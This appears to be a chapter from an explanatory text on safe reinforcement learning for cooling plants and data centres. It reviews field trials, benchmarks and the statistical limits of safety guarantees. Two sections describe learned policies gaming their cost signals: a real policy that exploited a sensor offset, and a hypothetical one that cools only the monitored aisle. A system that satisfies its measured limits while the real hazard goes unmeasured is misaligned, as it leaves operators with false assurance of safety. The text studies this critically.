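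A failure in simulation is informative because the conditions are easier than in a live system. In Safety Gym, the robot gets at least 10,000 episodes in which violations do no harm, and a cost signal registers every violation. Its simulated distance sensors report each kind of object separately, so it doesn't have to learn to tell goals from hazards. If an algorithm can't keep to its limit under these conditions, there is little reason to trust it with a plant that has noisy sensors and allows one trial a day. Simulation also lets researchers compare two algorithms under the same conditions, which is rarely possible on a machine in service.

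Success in simulation is weaker evidence than failure of how an algorithm will behave in a live system. Ray and colleagues describe their environments as inspired by real problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them. Avoiding simulated vases is no evidence that a policy can control pumps safely. The test may also not include situations that are unfamiliar to the policy. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* acknowledges that the evaluation episodes of a driving task come from the same pool of scenarios as the training episodes.

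Researchers can make a simulated test more demanding by changing the simulated machine. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym*, a benchmark that adds repeatable disturbances to a robot's commands, its measurements, and its mass and inertia. They use it to compare learned policies with conventional controllers and with each other. For the cooling plant, a similar test could make a temperature sensor read two degrees low or a chiller respond five minutes late. The operator would learn whether the policy can handle those two faults, but not how it would respond to faults that nobody simulated.

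## What happened on live systems?

Few published trials have let a learned policy control a machine in service. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (March 2026) finds that field applications outside game engines, robotics and language-model training are rare and seldom well documented. Two detailed accounts concern cooling. In two commercial buildings, engineers gave the policy explicit limits and discarded any action that violated them. Engineers instead added a safety penalty to the reward in a Chinese data centre.

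### Google's data centres

The trials in commercial buildings grew out of a system that DeepMind developed for Google's data centres and described in 2018. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) outlines how it worked. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict the effects of different cooling actions. Among the actions that met the safety constraints, it picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's local control system checked that action before carrying it out.

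Su and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but one could also describe the program as ordinary prediction followed by a search. The safety limits work the same way under either description. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the algorithm in its building trials as similar to Google's and classes it as a form of policy iteration, in which the policy's actions produce new data, the new data improve the predictions, and better predictions change the policy. But those predictions extend only 15 minutes ahead, so the program does little of the long-range planning that distinguishes reinforcement learning from simpler methods.

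### The Trane trials

Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building management systems provider Trane Technologies, ran trials on two cooling plants. One plant cools several buildings at a university. The other is in a commercial building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both plants chill water, which pumps carry to the rooms. Before the trials, hand-written rules determined which machines ran and the target temperature, flow or pressure for each.

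The learned policy took over those choices. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements and set 12 values, such as the water temperature at each chiller and the number of pumps in use. Its reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, so the policy had to learn on the live plants. A plant produces only about 300 samples a day, and the facility managers expected the policy to match the old controller within a few weeks. CPO's experiments used at least 50,000 steps for each update, and one plant would need nearly six months to produce that many samples. Luo and colleagues retrained their prediction model every day on all the data collected so far, and the policy used the new predictions immediately.

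### Limits on actions and limits on readings

The policy had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. A typical action limit caps the target water temperature that the policy may send to a chiller. The program can check the action limits exactly because they apply to values it is about to send, so it never sends a command that breaks one.

A limit on readings might require the water supply to stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C) for the next 15 minutes. The temperature also depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building, so the program can only predict whether an action will meet this limit. Some limits also changed with conditions or settings. For example, the upper limit for one temperature depended on six other quantities, some measured by sensors and others chosen by the facility manager.

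The facility managers tolerated small violations of the limits on readings. A penalty could have allowed for this, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get anyone to name specific penalty values, which is the usual problem with fixed penalties. They also thought it impossible to guarantee that future readings would stay within their limits. They therefore designed the policy to keep to the limits *if the prediction model is correct*, and made manual corrections where that wasn't enough.

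The limits on readings are still hard constraints in the sense defined earlier, because the program discards any action it expects to break a limit, however much energy the action would save. Luo and colleagues use "hard" to mean a guarantee that the limits will hold in practice, which they don't offer.

### Searching for a permitted action

At each step, the program generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the action limits. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the energy use and the highest or lowest value that each reading with a limit will reach in the next 15 minutes. The networks have the same design but start from different random weights and are trained on the data in a different order, so their predictions differ most where data are scarce.

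Write $\mu$ for the networks' average prediction of a reading's peak, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of their predictions, and $u$ for the limit. An action stays in the search only if

$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

The table shows three candidates under the 45°F limit, with invented numbers.

| Candidate | Average predicted peak | Standard deviation | Peak plus margin | Predicted power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
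| 1 | 44.3°F | 0.9 | 45.2°F | 295 kW | discarded |
| 2 | 44.6°F | 0.2 | 44.8°F | 310 kW | chosen |
| 3 | 43.5°F | 0.3 | 43.8°F | 330 kW | permitted |

Candidate 1 would use the least power, and its average predicted peak is lower than candidate 2's. The program still discards it because the networks' predictions for it differ too much.

In 95% of steps, the program picks the permitted action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a margin for the spread in the networks' energy predictions. In the other 5%, about 14 steps a day, it explores by choosing at random among the permitted actions, favouring those that look promising but uncertain. These actions have passed the same check on readings, so the program explores only where it predicts that readings will stay within the limits.

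The margin covers only part of the uncertainty. Each network learns to predict the average peak, and the standard deviation measures how much the networks' predictions differ, not how much the weather varies. With plenty of data, all ten might predict a peak of 44.9°F while the real peaks range from 44 to 46°F. The margin would then be close to zero, and the program would permit an action that breaks the limit nearly half the time.

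Early versions of the model had a worse failure. The old controller had kept many settings the same throughout the historical data, so the networks learned to predict from the weather and the load, and their predictions often didn't depend on the action. Such a network predicts the same temperature for every candidate action, so the check either passes them all or discards them all. The usual measure of prediction error doesn't reveal this problem. Dalal and colleagues saw something similar in simulation, where a model that fitted its data better made a worse safety layer.

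Luo and colleagues detected the fault by checking the model against a few dozen relationships that cooling engineers expected to hold, such as two chillers using more energy than one at low load. They changed one input setting at a time and compared the resulting change in the model's prediction with the expected change. To fix the fault, they restricted each prediction to the measurements and settings that mattered for it. They also trained only on data from the learned policy, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much.

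Some actions have consequences that last longer than 15 minutes. To limit wear, a chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before stopping one, the program would need to predict whether the others could meet the cooling demand for two hours. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules, based on engineers' advice and past data, to set how many chillers ran. The learned model controlled the other settings.

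### Conflicting limits and the old controller

The old controller ran the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the learned policy's commands. The building management system also applied its own safety checks and could change a command before passing it to the equipment.

The old controller automatically took back control if the policy broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount, or if the program failed to produce an action. Staff on either side could also stop the policy whenever its recommendations worried them. After a manual stop, Trane had to switch the policy back on by hand.

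Sometimes the program had no action to send because the limits contradicted each other. For example, one limit might require at least two pumps to run while another caps the flow below the least that two pumps can deliver. No action satisfies both, though each limit looks sensible alone. When this happened, Luo and colleagues found the conflicting limits and worked with Trane to fix them. Facility managers can easily judge whether a given situation is acceptable, but they had never had to write down every requirement in advance as an inequality.

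Other limits left the policy some actions but were stricter than necessary. Luo and colleagues regularly compared the two controllers' decisions and several times found that the old controller had taken an action that the limits had stopped the policy from choosing. They relaxed those limits too. This was reasonable, since the old controller's record suggested that the actions were acceptable, but it makes the violation counts harder to interpret, because a reading that counted as a violation early in a trial might not have counted later.

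Whether a limit is met in practice also depends on the sensor that measures it. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The limit of 45°F applied to the main sensor, so the policy learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F. That saves energy and meets the requirement as written. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the policy would have sent out water 2°F too warm without recording a violation.

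### Savings and violations at the two sites

Each trial lasted three months, with the learned policy and the old controller running the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each handover so one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and building loads, and weighted each comparison by how often those conditions occurred.

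The learned policy used about 9% less energy than the old controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned the old controller before the trials, so the savings might be larger at a typical plant. In one of the trials the savings grew over time. Luo and colleagues suggest this could be due to better predictions, software fixes or cooler autumn weather. At that site the policy saved most when the load was low and the weather cool, because there is less to optimise when equipment runs close to its maximum.

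A cooling plant has the least spare capacity on hot, busy days, so these are probably the hardest test of its temperature limits. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so they may have included few such days.

The policy kept readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. This is a weaker result than the claim in the paper's introduction that the savings were achieved "while satisfying system constraints". The paper plots the rates for one of the two sites, as averages over the trial, which don't show how large the violations were or how long they lasted. Both controllers sometimes broke limits that engineers had set too tightly.

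The comparison with the old controller still matters to an operator, who already accepts that controller's violations. If the learned policy breaks the same limits about as often and by similar amounts, the plant saves energy at no extra risk. But the old controller cut short the learned policy's worst violations by taking over whenever one exceeded the tolerated amount. The violation rate was therefore measured with this backup in place, and the policy alone might have done worse.

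### Penalties in a working data centre

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in a commercial data centre in China. Most of the researchers are at Tsinghua University, and several are at Global Data Solutions, a company that helped fund the study. They tested learned policies in two server rooms that host a large video-sharing website. Each room has 10 or 11 cooling units, which blow air over pipes of cold water. Every five minutes, the policy set the fan speed and water valve of each unit it controlled.

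The policies learned entirely from historical logs, with about 180,000 records from one room and 140,000 from the other. The reward subtracts energy use and penalties for heat:

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1 \sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_3 \sum_m o_m - \beta_2 \sum_n \ln\left(1 + e^{T_n - \rho_T}\right) - \beta_4 \sum_m \ln\left(1 + e^{L_m - \rho_L}\right)$$

Here $f_m$ is the fan speed of unit $m$, and its cube is proportional to the fan's power. The valve opening $o_m$ stands for the cost of cold water. $T_n$ is the temperature at sensor $n$ in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers, and $\rho_T$ is its limit, 25°C in this data centre. $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving unit $m$, and $\rho_L$ is its limit. The constant $r_0$ keeps the reward positive.

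With temperatures in degrees, the penalty for a sensor is close to zero well below the limit, is 0.69 at the limit, and rises by about one for each further degree. The penalty therefore discourages the policy from letting temperatures approach the limit but doesn't prevent them from exceeding it.

Zhan and colleagues set the weights $\beta$ so that each term averages 1 in the historical data. This may have made the temperature penalty very strong. Suppose every sensor had always read three degrees below its limit. Each sensor's penalty before weighting would be about 0.049, so the temperature term would need a large weight to average 1. If every sensor then rose to its limit, the weighted penalty would rise from 1 to about 14. Shutting every fan and valve would save only 2, because the fan and valve terms also average 1 each. The penalty is stronger if the old controller kept temperatures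 further below their limits.

The rooms may also have stayed cool because the training objective penalises the policy for actions that differ from those in the logs. The logs came from conventional controllers that staff had tuned to avoid overheating, so a policy that stays close to the logged actions keeps some of that protection, whatever the temperature penalty.

### Two thousand hours

The data centre's operator expanded the policy's control gradually. At first the policy controlled four cooling units in each room while the others stayed under their old PID controllers. After good results, it took over six units, and finally all of them. The table shows the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers'.

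| Units under the learned policy | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| four | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| six | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| all | 3.4% | 4.9% |

Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14% to 21% in the cooling units' energy use, which doesn't include the chillers that supply the cold water. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the valves slightly, which could have shifted some energy use to the chillers. However, in a check on each room, neither the water temperature nor the water pumps' speed changed much after the policy took over.

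The comparison is less careful than in the Trane trials, where the controllers alternated daily. The table's figures for the old controllers come from 14 hours in May. Its figures for full control come from 24 hours in Room A in November and 55 hours in Room B in late October. The servers used similar amounts of power in these periods, but other conditions may have differed. A longer comparison in Room B supports the savings better. The policy ran four units for 14 days, then the PID controllers ran them for another 14, and the policy used less energy at every level of server load.

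The researchers observed no violation of the temperature limits in more than 2,000 hours during 2024. How strong a safety claim those hours support depends on the test conditions as well as the statistics. The cold aisles stayed well below their limit, so saving energy seldom conflicted with staying safe. The PID controllers also kept the aisles below 25°C in the 14-day comparison. The trial therefore gives no evidence that the learned policy was safer or less safe than the controllers it replaced.

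The paper describes few safeguards at run time. The system filters out faulty sensor data and averages each command with the previous four to avoid sudden changes. It then writes the commands directly to the cooling units. The paper mentions no safety check on the commands and no automatic return to the PID controllers. In the early stages, however, the PID controllers still ran more than half of the units in each room.

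Averaging commands can also delay a response. If the servers suddenly need full cooling, only a fifth of the change reaches the fans in the first step, and the full change takes another 20 minutes. The delay may be harmless in a large room that warms up slowly, but averaging isn't a substitute for a safety filter.

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may not ensure safety in some special conditions, and suggest replacing them with a method designed for constraints. They tested the policy in only one commercial data centre. They are also building a start-up for industrial AI, which gives them a commercial interest in the method.

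### Comparisons on a small testbed

Zhan and colleagues built a small testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit, because the operator of a working data centre won't let researchers try methods that may overheat the servers. They lowered the temperature limit to 22°C to make the task harder. Each method ran the unit for six hours at low, medium and high server load. Their method stayed within the limit throughout.

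Two of the six rival methods, CCA and CQL, used less energy but performed poorly on the temperature limit. CCA was designed to learn by interacting with a simulator. There was no simulator here, so it had to learn from the same logs as the others, which may explain some of its failures. CQL is a popular method for learning from logs. Zhan and colleagues call their own method the most efficient at every load, presumably excluding these two from the comparison.

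Zhan and colleagues also compared their penalty method with FISOR, a constraint method, on the testbed's real equipment. FISOR uses logs to identify the largest set of states from which a policy can stay safe. It maximises reward inside this set and minimises violations outside it. Zhan and colleagues report that their penalty method did better overall, but it had a special model of heat flow that FISOR lacked, so the result doesn't show that penalties are better than constraints.

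Zhan and colleagues also trained policies with the normal weight on the cold-aisle temperature penalty, five times that weight and ten times that weight, and ran each for six hours at low and high load. All of them kept within the limit. The table gives the cooling unit's energy as a percentage of the servers', which is higher than in the data centre because the testbed is so small.

| Server load | Normal weight | Five times | Ten times |
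|---|---|---|---|
| low | 29.7% | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| high | 26.9% | 27.5% | 26.1% |

Changing the weight made little difference and did not consistently raise or lower energy use. The weight mattered far more for the simulated ant, possibly because the cooling policy also had to stay close to the logged actions, which limits how much any weight can change it.

The test did not include temperature-penalty weights below the normal one. Testing a policy with no penalty would have shown whether the penalty was needed to keep the testbed cool, or whether the logs or spare cooling capacity were enough without it.

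### Coal plants and other industrial systems

Zhan was also the lead author of DeepThermal, an earlier system for coal-fired power stations that did use an explicit constraint. It adjusts combustion in a boiler, where the settings affect both efficiency and safety. According to Su and colleagues, DeepThermal learned from one to two years of logs and treated the problem as a CMDP with a Lagrange multiplier. Engineers installed it in four large power stations in China. Each station had more than 800 relevant sensors, which the engineers reduced to 100 to 170 inputs, and the policy set 30 to 50 actions.

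The live tests lasted between an hour and an hour and a half. At three load levels, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48% from its starting value within about an hour. Su and colleagues report no violation figures and no comparison with a version without the constraint. DeepThermal shows that engineers have run a constrained policy on heavy industrial equipment, but such short tests provide little evidence about rare violations.

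Su and colleagues list several other projects:

- Siemens Energy and DEWA developed a controller for gas turbines that combines reinforcement learning with a simulated copy of the turbine, and installed it on four turbines.
- The telecommunications company TELUS and the Vector Institute ran pilots in small data centres, which showed a reduction of nearly 12% in annual electricity use.
- Learned policies took over the heating and ventilation of a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in northern Europe in 2020, and Su and colleagues report a 54% cut in spending.

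The list reveals little about constraints because Su and colleagues don't separate safe reinforcement learning from the ordinary kind. They argue that any method in real use must avoid violations anyway, but a trial is supposed to test whether it does. The Tsinghua policy had no explicit constraint and no recorded violations, while the Trane policy broke some of its explicit limits.

They conclude that engineers have so far used these methods mainly in small, low-risk systems. They advise against using them for the protective relays that isolate faults in a power grid, because the relays must respond within milliseconds, and for the grid's core dispatch, where even occasional violations are unacceptable. Buildings are a good place to start because a failure in one building poses little risk to the wider system.

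### Software services

Online services can run much larger tests than a cooling plant can, and many of their limits are easier to enforce. In an advertising auction, the platform tracks how much money each campaign has left and can stop bidding when the budget runs out. Like the 59 action limits in the Trane trials, this limit can be checked without a prediction.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes one such system, which set bids on Alibaba's search platform. The policy received the campaign's remaining budget as part of its state, much like the counter in Sauté RL, and adjusted a parameter of the bidding formula once an hour. The researchers trained it in a simulator that used complete auction logs to calculate the result of any alternative bid. A cooling plant's logs don't allow this, because they don't record what would have happened under other settings.

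In a live test with ten advertisers who bid on different keywords, the policy raised purchases per unit of cost by 35% over the platform's existing method. With a thousand competing advertisers, the gain shrank to 6% because the policies bid against one another. Also rewarding each policy for the advertisers' combined results increased the gain to 13%. These figures measure the value of the learned bidding, and none compares policies with and without information about their remaining budget.

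In a test similar to Trane's, the ride-hailing company DiDi alternated between a learned dispatcher and its existing one every three hours for two weeks in five cities. The learned part estimated how valuable it was to have a driver in each location. A conventional program then used those estimates to match drivers with passengers, so a bad estimate could lead to a poor match but not an impossible one. Driver income rose by 1.3% on average, though it fell by 0.7% in one of the smaller cities.

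Facebook used a learned policy to decide which notifications to send. A PID controller regulated how often it sent them by moving the threshold a notification had to reach. Stooke and colleagues used the same kind of controller to adjust a multiplier during training, whereas Facebook's acted on the finished policy's decisions. The survey reports more activity and more meaningful interactions but gives no figures.

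Companies also restrict exploration when real money is at stake. In a 2015 pilot at five hotels in Shanghai, a policy learned the average discount for each stage of the booking period. Any discount it tried at random could differ by at most one step from the best one known. This limits the loss from a single trial without requiring a model of demand. An engineer might similarly allow a cooling policy to change a temperature setting by only half a degree at a time.

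### What the trials isolate

The Trane trials measured the effect of replacing one complete control system with another. The new system had hand-written rules for the chillers, 59 action limits, predictions for 24 readings, an uncertainty margin, the building's own checks and the old controller in reserve. Luo and colleagues didn't test the system with any of these removed. They say there wasn't enough time, because each version would have to run long enough to cover a wide range of weather and load.

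A rough calculation shows that a three-month trial can be too short to detect whether an uncertainty margin reduces violations. Suppose a plant breaks a limit on 10% of days without the margin and on 5% of days with it. Engineers would need about 430 days under each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they alternated the versions daily, this would take more than two years, while a three-month trial gives each version about 45 days. Rarer violations would take even longer to compare.

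Engineers could learn something sooner by recording how close each reading came to its limit. They could also log every action that the filter discarded. The log would show how often the filter intervened, but not whether the discarded actions would have caused a violation.

Zhan and colleagues tested their method with some parts removed, but those parts were meant to improve prediction and energy use. For instance, their model of heat flow has to respect time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the laws of physics stay the same if time runs backwards. The policy saved less energy without that requirement. The data-centre record comes from a policy with no explicit constraint, so it can't show what a constraint would add. It does show that a policy can run for a long time without one and have no recorded violations, at least in rooms with spare cooling capacity.

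The testbed would be a good place to measure the difference because its 22 servers run artificial loads. An hour above 22°C would do little harm, and researchers could repeat the same load pattern for each method. They could train four versions of the policy on the same logs: one with no temperature term, one with a fixed penalty, one with a learned multiplier and one with a filter on each action. One round, with each version run for six hours at each of three load levels, would take three days.

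## Why does neither a proof nor a clean record guarantee safety?

A safety theorem describes a mathematical model, so its conclusion applies to a live system only if the system satisfies the theorem's assumptions. A clean record comes from the live system, but it covers only the conditions that occurred during the trial.

### Assumptions that can fail in service

Many proofs assume that the program has the exact expected cost of a policy, or the exact slope of that cost. In practice, the program estimates both from samples, and searching through many policies makes it more likely that an error will make an unsafe one look safe. Suppose 1,000 candidate settings for the cooling plant all average 5 hot minutes a day, so none meets the limit of 4. If the measured averages have a standard error of 0.5, each candidate has a 2.3% chance of measuring below 4. About 23 of the 1,000 will then look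 feasible, and the program may install one of them even though the measurements are unbiased. CPO's bound allows for one source of error, the change in which states the system visits, but it is too loose to help at practical step sizes.

Most of the theorems also assume a fixed environment, in which the probabilities of moving from one state to another under a given action never change. In a real plant, filters clog, chillers age and operators install new servers. These changes matter most for guarantees that need a lot of data. If the hall gets new servers every five years, a bound that becomes useful after twenty years of learning never applies to it.

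Wachi and colleagues need a stronger assumption for their method, which tunes a trained policy's targets for return and cost on the live system. The theorem that justifies their statistical model assumes that the current state and action almost completely determine the next state. A sudden jump in server load would break this assumption. Their model also treats the errors in successive cost measurements as independent, but a hot week would shift all seven days' measurements in the same direction.

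Methods that assume a known safe starting policy also rely on past conditions. A controller that has kept a hall with 200 kilowatts of servers cool for ten years may not cope with 300 kilowatts. Wachi and colleagues call their version of this assumption mild, because engineers can start with low targets for reward and cost. But the actual cost can miss its target, so someone still has to measure it on the live system.

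The standard proofs also assume that the policy observes everything relevant about the state. Suppose the plant has no sensor for clogged air filters, and the policy produces 2 hot minutes a day when the filters are clean and 40 when they are clogged. If they are clogged on 5% of days, or about 18 a year, the average is 3.9 minutes a day, which is within the limit. But those 18 days may be consecutive, and the hall would then overheat for 40 minutes on each of them. The policy observes the hall getting warmer but can't distinguish a clogged filter from a brief surge in load, which needs a milder response.

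### Optimising a flawed cost signal

A limit on cost protects the servers only if the cost signal measures the real danger. A minute counts as hot when the plant's sensors read above the safe temperature, but the servers are damaged when their chips get too hot. Sensor and chip temperatures may have risen and fallen together for years under the old controller, but they can stop doing so once a program starts to search for cheaper ways to keep the count of hot minutes low.

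Suppose it takes 100 kilowatts to cool the whole hall, but only 60 to cool the aisle where the sensors are. The sensors record no hot minutes under either setting, and the second earns more reward. If the program happens to try a fan setting that sends more air towards the sensors, training will reinforce it. Raising the multiplier doesn't help, because zero recorded hot minutes times any multiplier is still zero. A safety filter that uses the same sensors will also let the setting through.

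In the Trane trials, the policy exploited a difference between two sensors' readings and set a chiller 2°F above the limit, apparently without harm.

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, propose a statistical test for learned policies and state that it doesn't address undesirable behaviour the user never considered. A separate measurement can reveal some of these problems. For example, operators could record chip temperatures without using them in the reward or the cost. If the chips get hotter while the hall's sensors show no change, the cost signal no longer reflects the danger. If engineers then add chip temperature to the cost, they need another independent measurement to check the new signal.

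### Two thousand clean hours

The trial in the Chinese data centre recorded no violation of its temperature limits in more than 2,000 hours. To see how much this proves, suppose that every hour has the same probability $p$ of a violation, whatever happened in the other hours. The probability of 2,000 clean hours is then

$$(1-p)^{2000}$$

This equals 5% when $p$ is about $3/2000$, or 0.0015. If $p$ were any higher, the chance of at least one violation would exceed 95%, so 0.0015 is the 95% upper bound on $p$. A year has 8,760 hours, so the record is compatible with up to about 13 violations a year.

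The true number may be zero, but 2,000 hours are too few to establish that. A plant that breaks its limit once a year on average has an 80% chance of getting through 2,000 hours without a violation. Operators would need three years without a violation to bring the upper bound down to one a year, and thirty years to bring it down to one every ten years.

Hours on the same day aren't independent, because they share the same weather and equipment. Suppose a day is either safe or has ten hot hours. The 2,000 hours then amount to only 83 independent days, and the upper bound is about 13 hot days a year, or 130 hot hours instead of 13. If overheating comes in week-long heat waves, the record contains only 12 independent weeks, and as many as one week in five could still be hot. Ten halls at the same site would collect hours ten times as fast, but the same heat wave would affect them all.

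The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trial. Suppose a policy always overheats the hall when the outdoor temperature is above 35°C, which happens on ten days every summer. A trial from September to November would find no violations, even if it were repeated every autumn. In the Chinese trial, the cold aisles stayed well below their limit, so the record contains little information about how the policy behaves near that limit.

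The Trane system retrained its prediction model every day, so no version of the model had a record longer than about a day. Three months of operation are evidence about the whole procedure, including the retraining. To apply that evidence to tomorrow's model, an operator has to assume that the next retraining will go about as well as the earlier ones.

### Estimating a new policy's cost from old data

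Engineers can often estimate a policy's cost before deploying it by using data collected under a different policy, an approach called off-policy evaluation. Importance sampling, a common method, gives more weight to logged actions that the new policy would choose more often than the old one did, and less weight to the others.

Suppose the old policy picks setting B at random on 10% of days and setting A on the rest. In a log of 100 days, 10 used B, and each of those had 10 hot minutes. Suppose a new policy would use B on 20% of days, so each B day in the log counts double. The estimated average is then $10 \times 10 \times 2 / 100 = 2$ hot minutes a day.

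The estimate is uncertain because there are so few B days. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) therefore uses a one-sided Student's t-test to calculate an upper confidence bound on the new policy's expected cost, and releases the policy only if the bound is below the limit. The table applies this rule to three new policies for the plant, with a limit of 4.

| Days on B | Estimated hot minutes a day | 95% upper bound | Release? |
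|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 3.0 | yes |
| 30% | 3 | 4.5 | no |
| 40% | 4 | 6.0 | no |

The plant can still reach 30% in stages. After about 100 days of using B 20% of the time, the new log should contain enough B days for the 30% policy to pass the test. If the plant stayed at 10%, collecting enough would take about 220 days. The 40% policy has a true average of exactly 4, so more data would not reliably make it pass.

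Importance sampling has two serious limitations on equipment like this. It works only if the old policy sometimes chose the actions that the new one prefers, and many rule-based controllers never vary their choices. If the log contains no B days, no weighting can be used to estimate what B does. The weights can also become extreme when a policy makes many decisions, because the method multiplies together one ratio per decision. If the new policy is just 1% more likely than the old one to choose each logged action, the weight for a day of 1,440 one-minute decisions is about 1.7 million. A few logged days can then determine the whole estimate.

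Thomas and colleagues choose at random between whole policies at the start of each run, much as the plant tosses a coin each morning between A and B. Each run then needs only one ratio instead of this long product.

### High-confidence tests

Thomas and colleagues turn the decision about release into part of the learning algorithm. Later papers usually cite the 2019 version of this work. Write $D$ for the data, $a(D)$ for the policy that algorithm $a$ produces from the data, and $g$ for a measure of undesirable behaviour that is above zero when the policy is unacceptable. The algorithm must satisfy

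$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D)) \le 0\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

For the plant, $g$ could be the expected number of hot minutes a day minus 4. The probability refers to the data, because a given policy either meets the limit or doesn't. If $\delta$ were 5% and engineers repeated the whole process with many fresh logs, at most one repetition in twenty would lead them to install a policy that breaks the limit. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

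The algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a candidate policy and the other to calculate an upper confidence bound on $g$. If the bound is above zero, it returns "No Solution Found" and the plant keeps its old controller. Splitting the data counters the selection effect described earlier, because a candidate that looked safe by luck in the first part has no such advantage in the second. However, the method suits only systems that can keep running without a new policy.

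The amount of data needed depends on how strict the test is. Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid bound for any distribution of costs within a known range. A day can have from 0 to 1,440 hot minutes, so confirming at 95% confidence that a policy 1 minute under the limit is safe would take about 3.1 million days, or 8,500 years. Student's t-test needs about 70 days if the daily count has a standard deviation of 5.

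The t-test is less reliable when the danger comes from rare events. Suppose the hall overheats for 400 minutes on one day in 50 and not at all on the others. It then averages 8 hot minutes a day, twice the limit. But there is a 24% chance that 70 days of data contain no hot day, in which case the policy passes. That is well above the test's intended error rate of 5%.

Thomas and colleagues found a similar difference in data requirements when they fitted a straight line to artificial data while limiting discrimination between two groups. The version using Hoeffding's inequality needed about 500,000 data points to return a solution more than half the time, while the t-test version needed about 1,500. The t-test version is looser, but it still kept its error rate below the chosen 5% in this example.

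They also tested a version of the method on simulated treatment for type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before a meal, and the constraint was that a new policy should not make dangerously low blood sugar more common. The algorithm could improve the treatment with three to six months of data, and it returned no unsafe changes in 200 trials. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. However, the patients were simulated, and by the calculation used for the 2,000 hours, 200 trials without an unsafe change are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%.

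A policy that passes the test can have much more than a 5% chance of being unsafe. Suppose engineers test 100 candidates, 90 of which are unsafe. If 5% of the unsafe candidates and half of the safe ones pass, the plant gets 4.5 unsafe policies for every 5 safe ones, so nearly half of the installed policies are unsafe. That share is smaller when more of the candidates are safe to begin with.

The risk grows with each release. If the plant runs the procedure every month with $\delta = 5$%, and the twelve logs are independent, the chance that at least one run installs an unsafe policy can be as high as 46%. To keep the risk for the year below 5%, each test needs a $\delta$ of about 0.4%, which requires more data.

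*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares high-probability guarantees, which are more cautious, with guarantees about expected values, which are tighter on average but allow occasional violations. Neither kind is always better. The paper also points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify a policy it produces but can't regulate one that somebody else has already trained, so an operator who buys a finished controller needs other protection.

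*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the same approach to chatbots. It splits the data in the same way and defines $g$ using the expected harmfulness of a model's answers. But all such tests assume that the conditions in the data will continue after release, so a cooling policy that passes a test on winter data may still be unsafe in summer.

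### Margins and staged release

Some errors in training and testing matter less if the operator leaves a margin. If the plant can tolerate 4 hot minutes a day, engineers can train the policy with a limit of 3. The policy then meets the real limit even if it exceeds the training limit by up to 1 minute a day in service. At the rate calculated earlier, this margin reduces electricity savings by 0.6 percentage points. But engineers have to guess how large the error could be, and a stricter limit on hot minutes doesn't help if the sensors fail to record them.

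Operators can then run the policy in parallel with the old controller, logging its proposed actions without carrying them out. This costs almost nothing and can reveal missing outputs, commands outside the equipment's range and large differences from the old controller's actions. Because the policy's actions are never carried out, the trial can't show their long-term effects, and even six months of it add no hours to the policy's safety record in service. Suppose the policy proposes to shut down a chiller at 10:00. The old controller keeps the chiller running, so at 10:05 the policy receives readings from a cool hall and may propose something equally drastic. The trial doesn't show how the policy would have responded to the warmer hall that the shutdown would have produced.

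The next stage can give the policy control of part of the plant, as in the Chinese data centre, where it first ran four cooling units in each room. This limits the damage from a mistake, but the units still under the old controllers may compensate for the mistake and hide it. A policy that works well with four units may have trouble with all ten. Operators can also begin in mild weather and at low loads, as long as they treat the move to summer conditions as a new stage and don't rely on the record from spring.

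### Digital twins

Engineers can use a digital twin, a simulation of the system that they update with data from the real one, to test a policy in conditions too dangerous or rare for a live trial. They can simulate a heat wave in January, or stop two chillers at once, without risking any servers.

In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a framework that keeps a collection of policies trained by different methods. As part of normal operation, it tests candidate policies in a digital twin of a data centre's cooling system, and an expert verifies the results. In case studies on a real data centre's cooling system, they report that the framework used up to 4.09% less energy than conventional control without breaking the centre's service agreements.

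The twin needs to be accurate in the conditions that matter. Zhang and colleagues note that models trained only on data generalise poorly to conditions outside that data, while detailed airflow simulations are often too slow for real-time control. They therefore favour hybrid models, which learn from data and are penalised for breaking the laws of physics. This should help in unfamiliar conditions, but physics alone can't reveal a blocked vent that nobody has included in the model.

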